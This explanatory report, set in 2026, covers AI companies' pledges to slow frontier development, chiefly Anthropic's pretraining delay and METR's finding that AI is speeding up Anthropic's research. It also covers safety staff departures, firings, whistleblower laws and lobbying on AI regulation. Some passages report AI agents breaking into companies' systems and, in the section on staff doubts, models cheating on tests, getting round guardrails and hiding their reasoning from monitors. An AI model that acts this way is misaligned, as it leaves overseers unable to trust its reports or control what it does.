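- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.
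- It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It is moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models.

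Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A delay therefore looks sensible, since a company with so many flaws has good reason to fix them before it creates a more powerful model that thieves would want.

The delay sets Anthropic back in a close race. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", and at twice the old pace of progress, six weeks brings about as much progress as 12 weeks used to. But the loss is smaller if other research continues. While it waits, a company can keep improving its older models through reinforcement learning and look for better methods, so the January run could start from a better design than the November run would have.

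The 14-day rule probably slows Anthropic's work less. If a new model would make its researchers 20% faster than the previous one, using the older model for another 14 days would lose them just under three days of work (0.2 × 14 = 2.8). The rule could still be valuable, because it gives the safety team two weeks to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it helps design its successor. Amodei called the rule an experiment. He wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic is waiting voluntarily.

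Amodei said that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. The company's motives were probably mixed. Stolen models would hurt its business as well as the world, and its Responsible Scaling Policy already required ambitious security projects once it met the research threshold. But a company can improve its security without postponing a training run, so the policy doesn't explain the delay. Outsiders can't rule out that the run would have started late anyway.

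Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of how much the delay cost the company, because index funds had to buy the shares for unrelated reasons and investors already knew about the delay. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had disclosed it on 26 October in its filing for the share sale.

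Tech Trenches sees that as evidence of spin, since Anthropic presented the same decision first as a risk to investors and later as leadership on safety. But the earlier disclosure also makes the delay more believable. In the filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors, which could have discouraged the investors it was asking for $81 billion. Companies can also face legal penalties for false statements in such filings.

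thezvi has a different complaint, about the promise to stop if Anthropic ever concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. He finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks it is possible now, or of how the company would discover that it wasn't. Without a stated test, the promise resembles the stopping rules that Anthropic has already given up, except that it is vaguer.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

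The clearest cases come from the two companies that talk most about slowing down, though this may be partly because other companies don't announce their delays. Meta has one possible case. Zuckerberg said it held back an AI agent for several months in 2026 to make it more secure. Security is a safety reason, and the delay could have lost Meta sales or users. But insecure agents are also hard to sell, so Meta may have had a commercial reason to wait, and the public has only Zuckerberg's word for how long the delay lasted and why.

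Hassabis, for Google, and Musk, for xAI, endorsed Amodei's essay. In the remarks Berkowitz quotes, neither man named a model that his company would delay. Either company may still have held one back, since a company can postpone a model without telling anyone it exists.

Google and Meta both had reasons to consider a delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the summer's incidents. Meta's Muse model got into another company's systems during a security test after a configuration error gave it internet access. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google did not disclose this until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Six days before that disclosure, Amodei had written that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. The Gemini break-ins were a less severe version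 of that attack.

In February and March 2026, Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, took part in an outside pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### What came out before and after the pledge

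If the companies had stopped releasing powerful models because of Amodei's essay, there should be a gap in releases after 12 September. The table lists the main releases and withheld models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It leaves out smaller releases, which would make the schedule look busier.

| 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | Holds back Mythos |
| July | Anthropic | Finishes training an internal model ("Model 2") |
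| August–September | Anthropic | Finishes training another ("Model 3") |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| **12 September** | **Anthropic** | **Amodei calls for a slower pace; Musk, Altman and Hassabis agree** |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna; halts some training with external tools |
| 28 September | OpenAI | News breaks that it has cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
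| September–October | Anthropic | Finishes training a third internal model ("Model 4") |
| 13 October | Google | Publishes its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces the pretraining delay and the hold on general releases |

There was no gap in releases after the essay. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days later, and both it and OpenAI released stronger models within ten weeks. This doesn't break the pledge as Amodei worded it, because he asked only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. A company could do that and still release a model every month if its safety work were fast enough, and release dates can't show whether it was.

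Anthropic announced its hold on general releases three weeks after its main launches of the year, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, when it had new products to sell. The cost to the company will depend on how long the hold lasts once competitors release something better.

### Speeding up while holding back

Unreleased models matter more for the danger Amodei described, because a developer's own researchers can still use them to design the next models. Withholding a model may even leave more computing power for research, because the company isn't using those chips to serve it to the public. Holding back Mythos reduced the risk of public misuse but did not by itself slow recursive self-improvement.

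Anthropic's work did get faster in those months. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in April to June 2026 as in 2021–2024, and most of that quarter fell within the Mythos hold. Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But all the standard economic models Kwa (2026) tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. AI may also write longer code than people do, which would make the eightfold figure misleading.

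Better evidence came in November from a METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

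The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR found that Anthropic's score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models are a large part of this result. They rule out the view that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in speed, which someone could argue from the public models alone, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had finished training three of these internal models between July and October, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff who used the strongest one said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come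 from informal polls and interviews, and the overall pace had only doubled, so staff may have overestimated their gains or run into other limits, such as the time experiments take.

METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its computing power faster. Its best guess was that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

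The estimate of 2 is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the real figure were 1.3 or 3, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do, in which case the higher figure may better reflect its progress.

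The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. But METR thought it might be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen recently and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful models had become in practice.

METR's finding does not prove that Anthropic broke its September pledge. Amodei wrote the essay because AI was already speeding up, and METR's work ended less than seven weeks later, too soon to measure any slowdown. But by METR's finding, Anthropic would have to cut its current speed by about half to return to its pace of 2024 and 2025, and a six-week delay to one stage of training is a small part of that.

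### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to say when a redaction affected them, but it warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat. The safety argument is fair, since publishing a method for faster research would help every competitor, including careless ones. But the details were also commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't tell whether safety or business interest explains a particular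 redaction.

An earlier omission is harder to defend. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report put the best estimate just under 2 and said that Anthropic might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

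Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also set its threshold at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The private report said its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so Anthropic could honestly believe it was still below the threshold. But the public read an unqualified "not yet" three months before the company announced that it had met the threshold. While asking everyone to take the acceleration seriously, the company made it sound a little slower than its private estimates suggested.

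### Can outsiders check the delay?

Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's pause is one "you cannot see", because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. The blog makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule, because Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge this, but it doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of how staff used the new model.

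In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which he had proposed partly so that outsiders could verify promises about pace. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to ABC News, he had in mind outsiders with offices, access badges and company laptops. McCandlish has said more generally that the more access reviewers have, the better they can spot situations like the acceleration METR found.

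As of early December, the companies had delivered only part of the original commitment. thezvi called that commitment excellent but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators full employee-like access. Even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect, and letting outsiders see everything is expensive and annoying. OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors also fell short of what Altman had promised.

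METR had unusually good access for its study of Anthropic's acceleration, though McCandlish says the study was separate from the embedded evaluators. METR got most of the data it asked for and met frequently with two of the company's leading experts on the question. Anthropic still withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and some topics were excluded from the interviews. An employee working on the same question might have faced some of those limits too, but their findings would not have gone through a redaction process before publication.

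Secrecy is a weaker excuse for not verifying the delay. Explaining why research has sped up could help competitors, but confirming that a training run had not started by 15 December would reveal almost nothing, especially since Anthropic has already announced the schedule. An evaluator could check the original plan and the computing logs, then publish one sentence saying whether the company had delayed the run as promised. The 14-day rule would be harder to check because someone has to decide whether each project improves safety or capability, and many do both. Anthropic could let the evaluators decide and publish how often they disagreed with the company.

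## What happens when a company's own staff say the danger is too great?

Employees who aren't formal evaluators can still learn when a training run started or what a new model did in testing. They are often the first to see that something is wrong, and they have the most to lose by saying so. Their warnings matter only if someone with the power to stop a model acts on them.

### Who has the final say

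OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise Altman, and the board can reverse his decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. A spokesperson said the rotation would balance experience with fresh perspectives. The rotation also means that a leader who advises Altman against a release will probably need another job at his company within a year.

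Anthropic has an unusual body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the plan in 2023: the founders would give control of the board to outside experts who stood to gain only a limited amount from the company's success. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* reported that when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the trust elected a majority of the directors. But a company belonging to the seven co-founders held 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, and the trust's power can be amended.

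Anthropic's trust can affect a decision about a model only through the directors it picks. The company has published little about how the trust uses that power, and there is no public case of the trust replacing a director over safety.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

In the best-known attempt to overrule an AI company's chief executive, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned five days later. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting on the reasons for the dismissal. Altman had allegedly misled one director into believing that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted a third, Helen Toner, off the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he thought Altman had misled executives.

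About 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman, and he came back. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and McCauley, both former board members, responded with a pointed statement about deception and manipulation. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

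The dispute was about honesty, not a particular dangerous model. But directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't judge a safety warning either. The episode also showed that a board's legal power means little if nearly all employees threaten to leave. Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty, or because they thought the board had explained itself badly, but many also owned shares that a collapse would have made worthless. Several of the staff most worried about safety, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed, though Leike did call on the board to resign.

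### The end of the superalignment team

Between February and May 2024, eight OpenAI employees known for their safety concerns left the company, by Transformer's count. They included Sutskever and Leike, who led the team that was supposed to receive 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work.

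OpenAI had fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

OpenAI then closed the superalignment team and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". By August, nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

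OpenAI has since broken up at least one more team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that early in 2026 the company reassigned the seven members of a group that promoted its mission of benefiting humanity, and made their leader chief futurist. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

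A reasonable argument for spreading safety researchers across a company is that they may have more influence when they sit beside the people who build the models. But a separate team has a leader who can ask for computing power and complain publicly when the company refuses, as Leike did. Researchers who report to the head of a product may find both harder.

### Two researchers leave Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there and an earlier, longer period at OpenAI. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

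Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies skip steps in overseeing their models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. He gave up his Anthropic shares but still had equity in OpenAI, and a post attacking both companies could only hurt the value of that equity.

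Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives* that Anthropic did not immediately comment but had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon but stayed, said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon's post. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, and Coxon's resignation made him want to say more. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

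Benton's next job was at METR. He argues that governments won't find the political will to slow AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to report accidents and near-misses and submit to independent checks. Someone who leaves for this reason may still hope to influence the company, because METR's staff may see more of Anthropic's work than most outsiders will.

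### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in simultaneous meetings. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. Wang had signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development and had said publicly that the industry was moving too fast.

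The most detailed account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for a leak. It suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help analyse the attack. OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. They lost their jobs a week later.

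OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

The researchers deny sharing any confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed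 an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI could be telling the truth. The design of a leading model is very valuable to rivals, and an employer may have good legal reasons for not publishing what it found on someone's phone. Korbak's first post also didn't mention the disappearing messages, though he and Balesni later said OpenAI's leaders had cited them as a reason. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

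But OpenAI has not identified any secret that any of the three gave away. Its explanation of Wang's dismissal is especially hard to follow, because the spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the email access itself. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly what it accused him of doing, which made the company look worse. OpenAI therefore had a reason to be vague this time, whether or not its case was good.

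The dismissals could frighten other staff even if all three broke a rule, because nobody else knows what the rule was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups. In a letter to the board and OpenAI's safety bodies, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups. This is practical. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" that autumn, it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, the same kind of secret OpenAI was protecting.

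OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to embed outside assessors. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, so it kept some outside oversight after the firings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats had meanwhile asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

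### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

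Employees had two main technical worries. Reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to cheat on tests and get round its guardrails, and the most advanced models were hiding more of their reasoning. Some reportedly gave explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" (Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*). Employees also feared that executives would put profit first and had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

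OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's point about internal models also applies to the models it has withheld.

Neither answer, as reported, disputes that staff hold these views. The report doesn't name the staff, so readers can't tell whether they had worked with the models or how many colleagues agreed. Two dozen people are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees. The concern about hidden reasoning has better support, from OpenAI's own tests of Astra.

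### What speaking up can cost

Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees stood to lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. William Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, told a Senate hearing that departing employees could not tell anyone about the agreement either. Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press covered his case.

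That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, while building a dangerous model may be legal.

Newer laws partly close this gap.

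| Law | Who it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | All employees, when they report violations of that law; only staff who handle critical safety risks, when they report a lawful danger | Violations of SB 53; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| New York's existing whistleblower law | Employees | What they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
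| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to breaches of that act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal AI-related law, security weaknesses and failures to respond to a specific danger |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* divides the California law's protections into two tiers. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) compares the law with federal rules for aviation, cars and railways, which cover contractors and allow them to report any safety hazard. It argues that SB 53 mostly helps people after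 harm has happened, and quotes a critic who says a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball".

The Labor Code section, as Counsel Stack prints it, requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so an employee doesn't have to wait for a disaster or prove that one is coming. The danger must still meet the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who has noticed only that a model deceives its testers might not qualify.

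The bigger limitation is that California's AI law protects employees only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate, and not when they go to journalists, METR, or the public. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send the whistleblower monthly updates, and report to directors and officers every quarter, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Companies may not use contracts to block protected reports, but San Francisco Public Press notes that the law doesn't address whether they can take back a whistleblower's equity.

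The EU directive goes further in that it can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities fail to act or there is good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. It covers only breaches of EU law, but these could include neglecting the AI Act's requirement that makers of the most powerful models assess and reduce severe risks. It probably offers little to an employee whose contract is in San Francisco. The American federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026 after he tried to fast-track it in September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

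Retaliation is also hard to prove. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Google had earlier dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led its Ethical AI team, after she protested the departure of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Google said she had broken its security policies. In both cases the public has conflicting accounts and no documents to check them against.

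### How much do staff warnings prove?

People who resign in protest are likely to be more frightened than those who stay, and because they have given up a career and perhaps a fortune, they have reason to insist that the danger justified leaving. Some departures aren't protests. One head of OpenAI's Preparedness team stepped down to work on healthcare as a self-described intern, and an Anthropic researcher who left in February 2026 did so partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

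The people who stay are a biased sample too. Many own shares, and anyone who badly wants a promotion or a colleague's respect has reason to keep quiet. A 2024 report for the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts, found that some worried employees stayed silent because they expected to lose influence if they spoke out (TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*). So silence is poor evidence that staff are content. But equity doesn't silence everyone. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI.

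Almost 1,400 people had signed the July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), when Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies. That is a large number of people to sign a letter about their employer's industry, though by Wang's guess roughly nine in ten staff did not sign.

Signing was also fairly safe, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed too. The signatories asked the US government to back work on tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to use them. They disagreed even about that request. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them, including a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred planning for it to panicking later.

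An anonymous survey of everyone at a company would be more informative than letters or resignations. The company could ask whether staff had seen a safety concern overruled and how confident they were in the next model. Companies already have the means to run such a survey, and publishing the results would reveal no trade secrets.

### What staff pressure has changed

The clearest example of staff changing a company's decision is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, when employees got the board's firing of him reversed within days. The next clearest is OpenAI's 2024 retreat from its threat to cancel former employees' vested equity, which took one man's refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement and a lot of bad publicity.

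The effect on the pace of development is harder to establish. On the day CNN reported the July letter, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Four days after Coxon resigned, four chief executives endorsed a slowdown. Coxon's post probably made it harder for them to say nothing. But Amodei had already signed the July letter, and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and news of further break-ins by AI agents came out in the same weeks. Coxon called METR's report a "holy s—" moment, so the attack may explain both his resignation and the executives' change of tone.

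No frontier developer is publicly known to have stopped a training run because employees protested. Staff have had more success with test results. OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, both after internal tests. A bad result gives executives a specific reason to hold back one product, and they can release another a few weeks later. Coxon objected to the race itself, which the Safety Advisory Group has no power to end. OpenAI's board could consider that objection, but most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

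## Do the companies support the laws their warnings call for?

Nobody inside one company can end the race that Coxon objected to, but a law could slow every American developer at once. Executives who say they can't slow down alone should therefore want such a law. Calling for regulation in general commits them to almost nothing, so their response to actual bills is a better test.

### OpenAI

Altman's position has changed the most. In 2023 he asked senators for federal licensing and outside audits. In May 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, as the Future of Life Institute records.

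OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them if a model did serious harm. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should write such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A company can sincerely prefer federal law, but less than eight months after the veto, Altman argued before Congress against licensing, the strongest kind of federal law. He could fairly say that an American licence wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who were catching up. However, it would have bound Google, Anthropic and Meta, OpenAI's closest rivals.

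By September 2026, Altman was again closer to his 2023 position. He and Amodei both said that the most advanced models needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI still wanted the federal government to do all the regulating, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) had reported in June.

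The company's conduct in the states is harder to judge. Bores, the New York legislator, accuses it of fighting audit requirements. In Massachusetts, OpenAI wrote to lawmakers in 2026 to object to the AI rules in a bill that Anthropic supported, but suggested something similar to an Illinois bill instead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. That counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because Illinois requires safety audits and a company that wanted no rules would be unlikely to recommend them. But OpenAI gives up little by suggesting this, since it has to comply with the Illinois law anyway.

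### Anthropic

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and got many of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. This was less than an endorsement, but it was more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta offered.

Anthropic took clearer positions in 2025. In June Amodei publicly opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI regulation for ten years, calling it "too blunt an instrument" (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). In September Anthropic became the first large AI company to back California's SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The company would have preferred a federal law but said that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*).

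Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law doesn't fully prevent this, because companies must follow their frameworks but can mostly decide what goes in them. Five months later, Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

Amodei has since cited Anthropic's support for SB 53 as a decision that required sacrifice. In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, reprinted by thezvi, he says that Anthropic backed the law when doing so was "politically perilous" and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Supporting it was politically risky because the White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Complying cost the company little, however, because it already did most of what the law required.

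Amodei's next proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), asked for much more. He explained that Anthropic had pushed only for transparency until then because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Now that models could find and exploit serious security flaws, he thought governments should regulate them like aircraft. Testers would check each powerful model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block any model that failed.

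In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with a few congressional offices. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describe its terms. At the end of November, Amodei published five principles for legislation. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) set them out. By then, Anthropic had put forward three versions of its policy in less than six months.

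| | June proposal | Draft bill, leaked in October | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined process |
| What they could stop | Release | Release and internal use | Release, internal use and training |
| How bad the risk must be | "Unacceptable" risk in any of the four areas | Imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or severe injuries | "Unacceptable" risk to the public |
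| Who tests | A government agency, or private testers it authorises and inspects | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Government agencies, or outside testers they license |
| Stricter state laws | Stay unless Congress passes a rigorous law | Congress overrides them on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Stay in most areas |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | None | None | About 60–90 days |

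The October draft was weaker than the June proposal in several ways but stronger in one, because it covered internal use. Critics were angriest that it combined a high bar for federal action with limits on the states. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin says the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to stop a dangerous model. State courts would lose that power, and the Commerce Department would have to show a federal judge that no alternative could prevent an imminent catastrophe. Bores points out that in June Anthropic said Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposal, and the draft's rules were not.

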